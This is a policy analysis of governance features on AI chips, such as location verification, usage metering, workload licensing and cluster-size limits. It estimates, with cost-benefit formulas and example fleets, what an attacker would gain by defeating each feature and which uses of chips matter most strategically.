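# What Attackers Gain by Defeating Different Governance Functions on AI Chips

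## What the four governance functions on AI chips do

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for training and running AI models. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known examples. A governance function is a feature of such a chip that reports on its use or limits it, so that someone can enforce a rule. Four functions recur in the policy literature: location verification, usage metering, workload licensing and cluster-size limits. Few AI chips have any of these functions yet, and whoever builds the functions will have to decide how much effort to spend protecting each one.

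Suppose an attacker holds 10,000 chips with all four functions and can defeat only one. The function they would choose may not be the one the designer should have guarded best, because the use of the chips that benefits an attacker most may not be the use that worries a government most.

### Why a rule may need enforcing after the sale

The United States restricts exports of AI chips because the models they train and run could help an adversary with cyberattacks, weapons design or mass surveillance. Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a handful of companies also dominate the chip supply chain. The Commerce Department imposed broad controls on sales to China in October 2022. A year later it extended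 licence requirements to dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on.

Chips can be diverted after they leave the seller. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Exporters are supposed to catch such buyers by checking them against an official blacklist, but a new shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create, and investigators can need years to expose one. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the diversion of chips to China and other unauthorised countries "indisputable",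 though nobody knows its volume.

A chip can be where its export licence allows and still do work that a rule forbids or that its operator should have declared. The EU's AI Act, for instance, puts extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators have no independent technical way to check the figures developers give them. The parties to a treaty limiting AI training would have the same difficulty and stronger reasons to lie.

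### The four functions

**Location verification** checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. In the version with the most support, servers at known places, called landmarks, send the chip a short message over the internet. The chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometres away, and in practice from much closer. Using several landmarks narrows the area down. The result goes to whoever runs the system, which CSET recommends should be a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. A failed check triggers nothing inside the chip, but it gives the regulator a lead, and the regulator may send an inspector.

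**Usage metering** produces a trustworthy count of the operations a chip has performed. The meter may count the operations directly or measure something that tracks them, such as clock cycles, data transfers or energy. The chip signs the reading, and a regulator, an auditor or a cloud provider compares it with what the operator declared. A mismatch changes nothing on the chip, but it gives the regulator grounds to ask what the missing operations were for. If a cluster has 10,000 chips and the readings cover only 8,000, the total is incomplete even if every reading is accurate, so O'Gara and colleagues also want regulators to be able to verify which chips made up a cluster.

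**Workload licensing** makes a chip run, or run a given job, only with a valid cryptographic licence. The licence is a small signed file, good for a set amount of work on one particular chip. The chip checks the signature against the issuer's public key, which is stored in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and then deducts from the allowance as it computes. It doesn't have to report the result of the check to the issuer. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. In a RAND Corporation scheme that Ansari describes, it falls to 1% of its normal performance until the owner obtains a new licence. This is weaker than a remote off-switch, which CNAS explicitly does not advocate, because a stolen chip with a month's allowance can keep working for a month.

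**Cluster-size limits** cap how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips or more, which must continually exchange intermediate results, so a cap on fast links is meant to prevent such training. One design groups chips into a fixed pod, where they communicate at full speed with each other but only slowly with anything outside. A proposal that came out of a Commerce Department consultation would limit the outside connection to less than 1 gigabyte per second. In another design, each chip authenticates the chips it is linked to, and a regulator can raise or lower the permitted number. In both designs, the chips enforce the limit themselves by slowing or closing unauthorised links. Each chip keeps computing within its permitted group, so the owner can still run most smaller jobs but not large-scale training.

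### Reporting and blocking

Location verification and usage metering are reporting functions. They only inform a verifier, and the chip works the same if they fail. Workload licensing and cluster-size limits are blocking functions, which stop or slow the chip when a condition is not met. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) makes nearly the same distinction, between "verification" and "operating licenses".

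An attacker who defeats a reporting function makes the regulator believe something false about the chips, but the chips can compute only what they could before. This concealment is worth roughly the loss it averts, such as a fine, a seizure or an end to further deliveries. If the regulator would not have acted on the truth, the attacker gains nothing.

An attacker who defeats a blocking function gains capability, because idle chips can now run, or chips that could work only in small groups can now train a large model together. This capability is valuable even when everybody knows the attacker has it. A government that has already been cut off from further chips and does not mind being accused might gain a great deal from breaking a licence check, but would gain little from faking a location report.

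Concealment is also harder than it looks, because a chip that stops responding or responds late draws attention. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that where the measurements cannot rule out a forbidden location, the regulator could assume the chip is there. The attacker therefore has to keep supplying believable false reports for as long as the secret matters. An attacker who does not mind being discovered can instead disconnect the chip from the internet.

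The distinction depends on what happens after the check, and a designer can change that. Ansari discusses "region locking", in which a chip shuts down if nobody can verify its location. An attacker who fakes the location of such a chip therefore gains capability. A meter becomes part of a blocking function if a licence uses its count, and a cluster-size function could report how many chips are linked without capping the number. Nobody can say how much breaking "location verification" or "metering" is worth without knowing what consequence the rule attaches to the result.

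### Keys, signatures and tampering

All four functions need a secret that the chip's owner cannot read and code that the owner cannot change. Both come from the chip's root of trust, which is the keys and start-up code that its other security features rely on. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, has a root of trust. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, and at start-up the chip loads only firmware with a valid signature.

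Attestation builds on the root of trust. It is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state, and a verifier can check the signature remotely. The reply to a landmark server and the reading from a meter both depend on attestation. If the owner could copy the signing key onto a second device, that device could answer in the chip's place, and the verifier could not detect the substitution from the signature alone.

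Manufacturers built these features to help cloud customers keep their data safe from other customers and from the company running the machines. In governance, however, the potential attacker is the chip's owner, who has physical access to it. CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial versions of the technology are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with that access.

Two properties describe how well a chip is protected against such an owner. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to alter the protected parts. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if it makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, and tamper-proof only if it defeats every attacker who matters. Some designs also respond to an intrusion, for instance by wiping the keys when someone opens the enclosure. Tamper evidence means that an alteration leaves traces an inspector can find,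 but it doesn't by itself prevent the alteration.

Ansari argues that protection should fit the class of adversary, and that tamper evidence is the right standard when the attacker is a state. The approach follows that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating at nuclear sites. The argument is good for chips that an owner has declared and lets inspectors visit. It is much weaker for smuggled chips in a building that no inspector knows about, because nobody will check them for traces of tampering. Tamper evidence is also more useful for meters than for licence checks, because an inspector who finds an altered meter can still correct the record, but may not find an altered licence check until after the model is trained.

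### What exists at the end of 2026

In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means production systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" means engineers have work to do but need no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without working prototypes, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear route to a product.

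| Function | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Closest existing product or feature, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Near-term in software; requires R&D in strongly tamper-resistant hardware | NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, on over 100,000 GPUs |
| Usage metering | Requires R&D | Performance counters and fleet-monitoring software |
| Workload licensing | Requires R&D | Intel On Demand, which sells access to features of Intel's own chips |
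| Cluster-size limits | Speculative on the chip; near-term for limits imposed outside it | No governance version on AI chips |

The rating for location software is already out of date. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (firms whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool began in 2025 as an optional service. Before its release, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that NVIDIA's location feature would use the GPU's own security features and time delays, much as the landmark scheme does.

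Still, the largest single data centres hold more than 100,000 chips, and a tool that helps a willing customer pass an audit has not yet been tested against an owner who wants to deceive it. CSET judged that timing-based verification is feasible at a "non-trivial" cost but has shortcomings that have received too little attention. Congress may require some form of it through the Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill in November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

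Chips already collect most of the data that metering needs. The H100 counts operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, and NVIDIA offers data-centre operators continuous monitoring of power use, utilisation and memory bandwidth across a fleet. These readings are meant to help operators run their data centres efficiently. Ansari notes that engineers designed the counters for debugging and that firmware interfaces can access them. Of the proposed designs, Ansari considers a meter built on these counters the least secure against a hostile owner.

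Attestation, which both reporting functions need, has improved slightly since April. Ansari described its main limit as the H100's protected mode not yet covering jobs spread over several GPUs. June documentation from Intel (2026) describes attestation for several H100 or B200 GPUs (the B200 is a newer NVIDIA model) together with the virtual machine that uses them. That is still far short of a large training run, which involves thousands of such machines.

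Calling cluster-size limits "speculative" may be slightly too harsh, since O'Gara and colleagues sketch a way to build them. The H100 has dedicated circuits to encrypt its traffic with the host computer, and later chips may well encrypt the links between GPUs too, because customers want that for security. Whoever issues the encryption keys could then decide how many chips join a cluster. Nobody has shown that this would hold against a determined owner, and it is unclear how fast a cluster's outside connections could safely be.

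The hardened versions of these functions will take years to reach wide use. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough chips in use have them. On those figures, a programme that began at the end of 2026 would reach wide coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In the meantime, manufacturers will keep shipping chips without these functions, and an attacker who can obtain those chips does not need to defeat them.

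## How to work out what an attacker gains from defeating a function

What an attacker gains by defeating a function depends on what they could have done with the chips anyway. Let D(n) be the value of the best use of n chips with one function defeated, and W(n) the value of their best use with that function working. All the other functions stay on in both cases. The gain from defeat is the difference:

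G(n) = D(n) − W(n)

The gain from defeating a function is the value of the forbidden work minus W(n), the value of the best work the rule still allows. Suppose a chip would earn $2 an hour on forbidden work and $1.80 on the best allowed work. Defeating the function is then worth 20 cents an hour, so leaving out W(n) would overstate the gain by a factor of ten. The gain would be the full $2 only if the rule left the chip with nothing to do. Defeating a function is worth little if the function rules out little or if the owner can satisfy it with a slightly worse lawful job.

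The gain also shrinks when lawful substitutes improve. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. As such methods get better, an owner has less reason to break a cap on fast links between chips, even if the cap is no harder to break than before.

The owner of a chip gains no more from defeating a reporting function than the penalty they avoid. The gain also can't exceed the extra value of the forbidden work, because the owner could obey the rule and lose only that extra value. If the forbidden work is worth an extra $17.5 million and the penalty is $10 million, a false report is worth $10 million.

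Keeping the other functions on matters because several may block the same job. A large unlicensed training run needs a way past both the licence check and the cluster-size limit. Defeating only one might gain the attacker almost nothing, while defeating both would gain the whole value of the run. Adding up the separate gains can therefore badly understate what an attacker gets from a flaw in the root of trust, which could defeat every function at once.

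### An example fleet

Take a fleet of 10,000 chips that runs every hour of the year, with each chip-hour worth $2:

10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 = $175.2 million a year

That is $17,520 per chip a year, assuming a price of $2 an hour and constant use. Real fleets lose time to faults and gaps between jobs, so 8,760 hours is too high. The price is too low for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the advertised median at $3.53 in mid-October. At the transaction price of $2.74, the fleet would be worth $240 million a year. Newer chips cost far more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, which would make a fleet of the same size worth about $834 million a year. Values based on rent rise in proportion to the price, so readers can scale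 up from the round figure of $2.

Rent is what the computing would cost on the open market. An attacker who can rent unrestricted chips for the same job would not pay more than that to unlock their own, but an attacker whom sellers and cloud companies refuse to serve might pay more. Rent also covers electricity and upkeep. An attacker who would run the chips either way pays these costs regardless, so they don't change the gain, but if the chips would otherwise sit idle, the attacker has to subtract these costs from the gain.

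Rental prices understate what a state may gain, because they reflect what commercial customers pay for computing and not what a government would give for a cyberweapon or a lead over a rival. O'Gara and colleagues warn that covert evasion could bring "significant economic or military advantages", and a state that gets one may not care whether the chips earned enough to cover their rental price.

### When an attack pays

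An attack has costs as well as a gain. It pays if

G(n) > F + cn + pL

F is the one-time cost of finding the break, and c is the cost of applying it to each chip. The chance that someone detects the attack is p, and L is the attacker's resulting loss, such as from fines, seized chips and lost future deliveries. All the terms have to cover the same period.

The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 modelled crime by weighing the gain against the chance of conviction times the punishment. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, applied this reasoning to thieves who find an unreported flaw in a computer system that many organisations use. Ansari's standard for deterring companies and non-state groups uses the same comparison, and requires that getting around a rule cost more than obeying it.

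The expected loss, pL, varies widely between attackers. *TEE-BFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025) models cloud providers that might collude to steal secrets from protected areas of their own processors. It assumes that physical access is enough to extract the secrets, so only the fear of being caught deters the providers. For a very large provider, it estimates the loss at $135 billion, a 7.5% fall in the value of a $1.8 trillion company, and the chance of detection at 15%. The expected loss is therefore about $20 billion, more than a hundred times what the example fleet earns in a year.

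The 15% is a weak estimate because it comes from research on how often authorities catch price-fixing cartels in a year, and the model applies it to a theft that may last only weeks. But even a 1% chance of losing $135 billion is an expected loss of $1.35 billion, so a company of that size would be foolish to tamper with 10,000 chips for money. By contrast, a shell company that a smuggler set up for a few thousand dollars has little to lose except the chips.

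CNAS and O'Gara and colleagues both distinguish covertly adversarial settings, where attackers will spend heavily but want to avoid being caught, from openly adversarial ones, where attackers don't care whether they are caught. In openly adversarial settings, pL is close to zero, so inspections and tamper evidence deter nobody, and any deterrence has to come from F and c.

The chance of detection may also rise with the number of chips altered. Schechter and Smith considered a thief who attacks many targets at once and loses everything if any one attack goes wrong. If each target holds the same loot and adds the same risk, the thief does best to stop when the chance of losing everything reaches about one half. In the fleet, if each altered chip adds a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk, the attacker would alter about 5,000 chips and leave the other 5,000 alone. A regulator who inspects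 a random sample of chips can therefore limit the scale of an attack without preventing it.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a licence check meant to protect fleets of 10,000 chips or more. Its main assumed opponent is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion to spend. If the project spent the whole sum on finding a break, F would be about $1 billion, and earning it back would take nearly six years of the example fleet's full value. An attacker with that budget therefore either wants to use many more chips than the example fleet has or has a motive other than their rental value.

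### Per-chip and reusable breaks

An attacker has to repeat a per-chip break on every chip, for instance by physically altering each one, so c is high even if F is modest. A reusable break, such as a flaw in software that every chip of one model shares, may cost a great deal to find but very little to apply again. Ansari thinks it economically implausible for even a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would spread through a whole production run.

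Smartcard evaluators have long separated these costs. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) rates attacks with separate points for "identification", the effort of demonstrating an attack for the first time, and "exploitation", the effort of repeating it when, for example, a script is already on the internet. A presentation by the industry body GlobalPlatform (May 2026) shows that evaluators still use this split under the EU's certification scheme, whereas the general method for other products combines the two. But the final smartcard rating is the sum of both scores, so two chips with the same total could differ greatly in how much it costs to break 10,000 of them.

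The break-even number of chips is easiest to find when every chip adds the same gain, g. The attack then pays once n exceeds

(F + pL) / (g − c)

provided that g is larger than c. Suppose that defeating a function is worth $6,000 per chip over a year, about a third of the chip's rental value, and that the attacker faces a 10% chance of losing $50 million. The costs in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

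| | Per-chip break | Reusable break |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding it (F) | $2 million | $40 million |
| Cost per chip (c) | $4,000 | $100 |
| Expected loss (pL) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Break-even number of chips | 3,500 | about 7,600 |
| Net gain on 10,000 chips | $13 million | $14 million |
| Net gain on 100,000 chips | $193 million | $545 million |

For the example fleet, the per-chip break and the reusable break are about equally worthwhile. An owner of 5,000 chips would profit only from the per-chip break, and an owner of 100,000 would much prefer the reusable one.

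Better protection also affects the two breaks differently. If the designer raises the attacker's cost per chip from $4,000 to more than $6,000, the per-chip break loses money on every chip, however large the fleet. Doubling the cost of finding the reusable break, to $80 million, only raises its break-even point to about 14,400 chips, so larger fleets would still be worth attacking.

The attacker also does not have to own all the chips. Schechter and Smith point out that an organisation can be at risk even if a flaw would cost more to find than a thief could take from that organisation alone, because the thief can use the flaw on everyone else who has the same system. Ten owners with 1,000 chips each are all far below the break-even point for the reusable break, but someone who found it and sold it to all ten could still profit if each owner's possible loss is proportional to its fleet. For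 a reusable break, n is therefore the number of chips of that design held by anyone willing to use the break.

### Three shapes of gain

The break-even formula assumes that the attacker's gain is **proportional** to the number of chips. This assumption fits a function that leaves chips idle or slow until the attacker defeats it, because each unlocked chip is useful by itself. If the chips would otherwise be idle, the gain is $17,520 per chip per year before running costs, whether the attacker has ten chips or 10,000.

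Sometimes the gain is **zero below a threshold**. Suppose a training run needs 8,000 chips linked at high speed and the finished model is worth $60 million. With the per-chip break from the table, unlocking 8,000 chips costs $34 million and the expected loss is $5 million, so the attacker makes a $21 million profit. An attacker with 7,000 chips would spend $30 million unlocking them and get nothing, whereas with a proportional gain they would have made a $7 million profit. Chips beyond the threshold add nothing, so an attacker with 10,000 would unlock only 8,000.

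Real thresholds are less sharp than this. A smaller cluster can often train the same model more slowly, or a slightly worse one in the same time. Still, where there is something like a threshold, a defence can fail on some chips and still work, as long as it keeps the attacker from unlocking enough of them to reach the threshold.

For a meter, the gain can also equal the value of **the use hidden above an allowance**. If the owner may use A chip-hours but uses U, and each is worth v, the gain is v × (U − A), or zero if U is below A. The example fleet can supply 87.6 million chip-hours a year. With an allowance of 60 million, the owner could hide up to 27.6 million, worth $55.2 million at $2 each. With an allowance of 90 million, the owner would gain nothing by defeating the meter, because the fleet can't exceed the allowance. As with any reporting function, the gain can't be more than the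 penalty for admitting the excess.

An owner who hides use above an allowance may not need to defeat the function on every chip. About 3,150 chips running all year would account for the 27.6 million hours, so the owner might pay the per-chip cost on fewer than a third of the 10,000 chips.

### How long a break lasts

An attacker gains from a break only until someone notices and stops it. Shamis and colleagues illustrate this with the stock market. Thieves who could see trades in advance would capture only part of the value people traded before the theft was discovered. In their main estimate, that was 6% of the total value at stake. Similarly, someone who unlocks a chip gains only the months in which the break works, which may be much less than the chip's working life.

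Schechter and Smith calculate the value of a flaw to a thief who uses it repeatedly as the expected profit from each use divided by the chance that a use exposes the flaw. Doubling that chance halves the value, even if nobody ever catches the thief. By the same calculation, a break that has a 10% chance of being exposed and closed each month lasts ten months on average.

At $6,000 per chip per year, an attacker gains $5 million a month from the example fleet of 10,000 chips. Over ten months, that comes to $50 million, just enough to cover the reusable break's $46 million cost, including the expected loss. If the monthly chance of exposure rises to 20%, the break lasts five months and brings in $25 million, and neither break in the table is profitable any longer. Better monitoring could therefore deter attackers as effectively as a chip that is much harder to break.

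The average matters less if the attacker has to finish something. If the chance of exposure is 10% a month, a six-month training run has a 53% chance of finishing unexposed. At 20% a month, the chance falls to 26%. An attacker exposed a week after the run ends keeps the finished model, but one whom the regulator stops in the fifth month keeps a partly trained model, which may be worth a lot or very little.

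All this assumes that a break ends once it is exposed, but it may not. CNAS proposes a security module that would prevent a chip from running until its owner installed the latest fixes, but an attacker who has defeated that module can ignore them, and no software update can repair a flaw in the silicon itself. If the owner keeps the chips out of reach, the break may last as long as the hardware, which O'Gara and colleagues put at around three years, with a new generation every two. If each generation fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to pay F again for the new chips, but the chips they have already unlocked stay unlocked. Over three years, the gain on the example fleet would come to $180 million, nearly four times the cost of either break.

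## Which uses of AI chips matter most strategically

A use of AI chips matters strategically if it changes what a state, company or criminal can do relative to everyone else, which rental prices don't measure. Five uses cover most of the worries behind the four governance functions: training a frontier model (one of the most capable in the world), running many copies of a strong model, improving an existing model, military or surveillance work, and small-scale misuse. These uses need very different numbers of chips, and a governance function can hinder only those that depend on something it controls.

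### From chips to operations

Researchers measure the size of an AI job by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The speed of a fleet is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times the utilisation, which is the share of the peak that the job achieves in practice. With a peak of 10^15 operations a second, close to the H100's, and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the example fleet's speed is:

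10,000 chips × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

At that speed the fleet reaches 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million.

The 40% may be too high. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on H800 chips, which have the H100's peak speed but slower memory and links. At 25%, the fleet would need 46 days to reach 10^25 operations. For reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, they assumed 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 10%, the same total would take 116 days. But chips compute faster if the developer accepts less precise numbers, and for a model trained that way Denain and Wu used a peak about 50% higher. Anyone who infers operations from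 a count of chips could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more, even if nobody is deceiving them.

### What each use needs

The largest training run on public record produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The example fleet would take four years to do that much work. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 145,000 chips of the same speed. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, though few figures exist for the largest models since early 2025 and the trend may not have held. A run five times larger than Grok 4's would take more than 700,000 such chips for 100 days. The chips in either run would need fast links, unless the developer accepted the limits of low-communication training.

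Running a finished model, known as inference, is much easier to divide up. A large model may occupy one server or several, whose chips need fast links to each other, but separate copies don't have to exchange anything. If 16 chips could run 40 AI agents at once (an invented figure), the example fleet of 10,000 chips could run 25,000 agents around the clock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its computing that year went to inference for around a billion users. That is very roughly one chip for every 1,150 users, so 10,000 chips could support a service for more than 11 million people.

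The agents could also do AI research, in which case they would need chips for their experiments as well as for themselves. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that a leading company in 2027 would use only 5% to 10% of its computing to run AI researchers, 35% to run their experiments and 20% to generate training data. If the owner of the example fleet divided it the same way, 500 to 1,000 chips would run the researchers and 3,500 would run their experiments.

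Improving an existing model can take far less computing power than training a new one. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training reinforces whatever led to good scores. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts. This is inference, so separate groups of chips can do it with little communication between them. The chips that update the model still need fast links.

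Few chip counts are available for these jobs, but arithmetic gives a rough range. Reinforcement learning that took 10^24 operations at 10% utilisation would occupy the example fleet for 12 days, or 1,000 chips for about four months. A fine-tuning job of 10^22 operations at 25% utilisation would take 100 chips less than five days. These jobs can improve a model substantially for the computing they use. Epoch AI notes that reasoning training, which uses both methods to make models better at solving problems, improves capability at a different rate per unit of computing than initial training does, and that additional computing probably yields more when spent on reasoning training in current models.

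The attacker needs a good model to start from, but good models are easy to get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that since January, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by four months. Developers can also train a model on answers collected from another company's model, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

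There are no reliable public counts of the chips used in military and surveillance systems. Most of the work is probably inference on streams of images, messages or sensor readings. An operator can spread this inference over many sites and must keep it running for years. If one chip could process video from 50 cameras (again an invented figure), 1,000 chips could process video from 50,000. Training the models for these systems would fall under one of the earlier uses.

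It is also hard to tell who is using chips for military work. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the American decision in January 2026 to license sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China on condition that sellers screen out military-linked buyers. It calls end use inside China "structurally very difficult" to verify, because owners can redirect chips after import and the state deliberately blurs civilian and military work. Some researchers estimated that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s. An army that wanted 1,000 chips could get them without smuggling by diverting about a tenth of a percent of those.

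In small-scale misuse, an individual or small group uses an existing model to commit fraud, hack or get help with a weapon. One chip may be enough, and a few dozen would be plenty. The work takes hours or weeks and needs no fast links between servers. It may not need an AI chip at all. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models able to run on a personal computer matched frontier capabilities less than a year after those capabilities first appeared.

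The table gives rough orders of magnitude, partly from the estimates above and partly from the illustrative calculations.

| Use | Chips | Fast links | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | More than 100,000 | Across the whole run | Months |
| Running many copies of a strong model | About ten for one copy, hundreds of thousands for a global service | Only within each copy | As long as the owner wants |
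| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | About 100 to 10,000, more at the frontier | For updating the model, less for generating attempts | Days to months |
| Military or surveillance use | Unknown, perhaps hundreds to thousands | Rarely beyond a server | Years |
| Small-scale misuse | None to a few dozen | No | Hours to weeks |

An attacker with 10,000 chips therefore can't train a current frontier model quickly enough to be useful, whichever governance functions they defeat, but they can do a lot with a model someone else has trained.

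### How leading developers divide their computing

Frontier training is a small part of what leading developers do with their chips, which weakens the case for building governance around it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that were never released. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on inference that year at $1.8 billion, so final training runs made up about 7% of its combined spending on R&D computing and inference.

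OpenAI might have been unusual, but estimates also exist for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their R&D spending on computing when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The two companies' budgets were much smaller than OpenAI's, at $141 million and $216 million respectively. At $2 per chip-hour, the example fleet could have supplied a year of computing for MiniMax's R&D, including experiments, in under ten months.

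These are shares of spending, and they probably understate final runs' share of operations because experiments leave chips idle more often. They are also averages over a year. A final run may occupy much of a company's fleet while it lasts, so a developer that spends a tenth of its R&D budget on final runs still needs a very large cluster for a few months.

Inference has been catching up with R&D in its use of computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, whereas R&D had the larger share in 2024. According to press figures that Epoch AI used, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for R&D in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing for inference. Final training runs have not always grown along with R&D. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, even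 though its projected R&D spending on computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

In 2026 the boundary between inference and research became harder to draw. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. When an agent designs and runs an experiment, the chip running the agent is performing inference, but the company gets research out of it. A rule that exempted inference to spare ordinary customers would also exempt this research.

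Developers may yet move computing back towards training as AI systems come closer to improving themselves, a shift Patel (2026) discusses in the podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. But this training would include many runs that never become a product, and a guard on the largest final run would not cover them.

Blocking the final training run would still hurt a company, since it has little to sell or use if it can't turn its research into a finished model. But the block wouldn't affect inference, or roughly 77% to 90% of R&D spending at the three companies in Denain and Wu's sample.

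### Which computing decides who is ahead

Some argue that the largest training runs decide strategic advantage. New capabilities have tended to appear first in models trained with the most computing, few organisations can afford such runs, and a finished model can be copied and used anywhere. On this view, a government that controls the runs can act before dangerous capabilities spread. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends a more modest version, in which the size of a run is used only to select models for closer examination, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. The case for focusing on the largest runs has weakened because less of a model's ability now comes from one enormous run, as developers have found large gains in reinforcement learning and used more computing to let models think for longer.

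Others think total computing matters more, because it limits both how much research a developer can do and how many copies it can run. The clearest recent argument is about the speed of research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI research had accelerated over the past year and that AI itself accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more chips to test their ideas. Allowing for those chips brings AI's own share below half, by Tadepalli's estimate, and strengthens the case for restricting R&D computing. The calculation uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

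progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D computing)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI agents. With labour fixed, halving computing power would slow progress by about 27%, and doubling it would speed progress up by about 37%.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much 10,000 extra chips would help different companies. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's R&D budget would rent about 8,000 chips for a year, and Anthropic's 2025 budget about 234,000. If neither hired anyone, the extra chips would speed up MiniMax's research by about 44% and Anthropic's by about 2%. The exponents are guesses fitted to leading companies and may not suit a small one, but the extra chips would surely help a company that is short of chips much more than a leading American one.

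That makes smaller fleets worth guarding, at least against rivals that can't buy chips freely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a reference estimate of around 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, of which the five best-supplied developers probably used less than half. The example fleet of 10,000 H100s is 0.06% of the world total. Chinese developers have much less compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 98,000, and 10,000 smuggled H100s would add about a tenth.

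A good objection to the total-computing view is that many useful ideas take little computing to find. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing it took to develop 36 improvements in training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett concluded that caps on computing would be unlikely, on their own, to slow such innovation dramatically. However, among the improvements that took significant resources, the computing needed doubled each year. If that continues, a developer without many chips will be unable to test a growing share of new ideas, though it can still copy those that others publish.

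The third position is that small, efficient models carry much of the danger, or much of the benefit, and that chip controls miss both. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the hardware-centred approach is outdated. DeepSeek released a competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals, and a country that spreads modest models through its economy may gain more than one that trains the best model first. The short lag of open-weight models behind closed ones supports this position, as does Epoch AI's October finding that the best open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models had six or seven months earlier.

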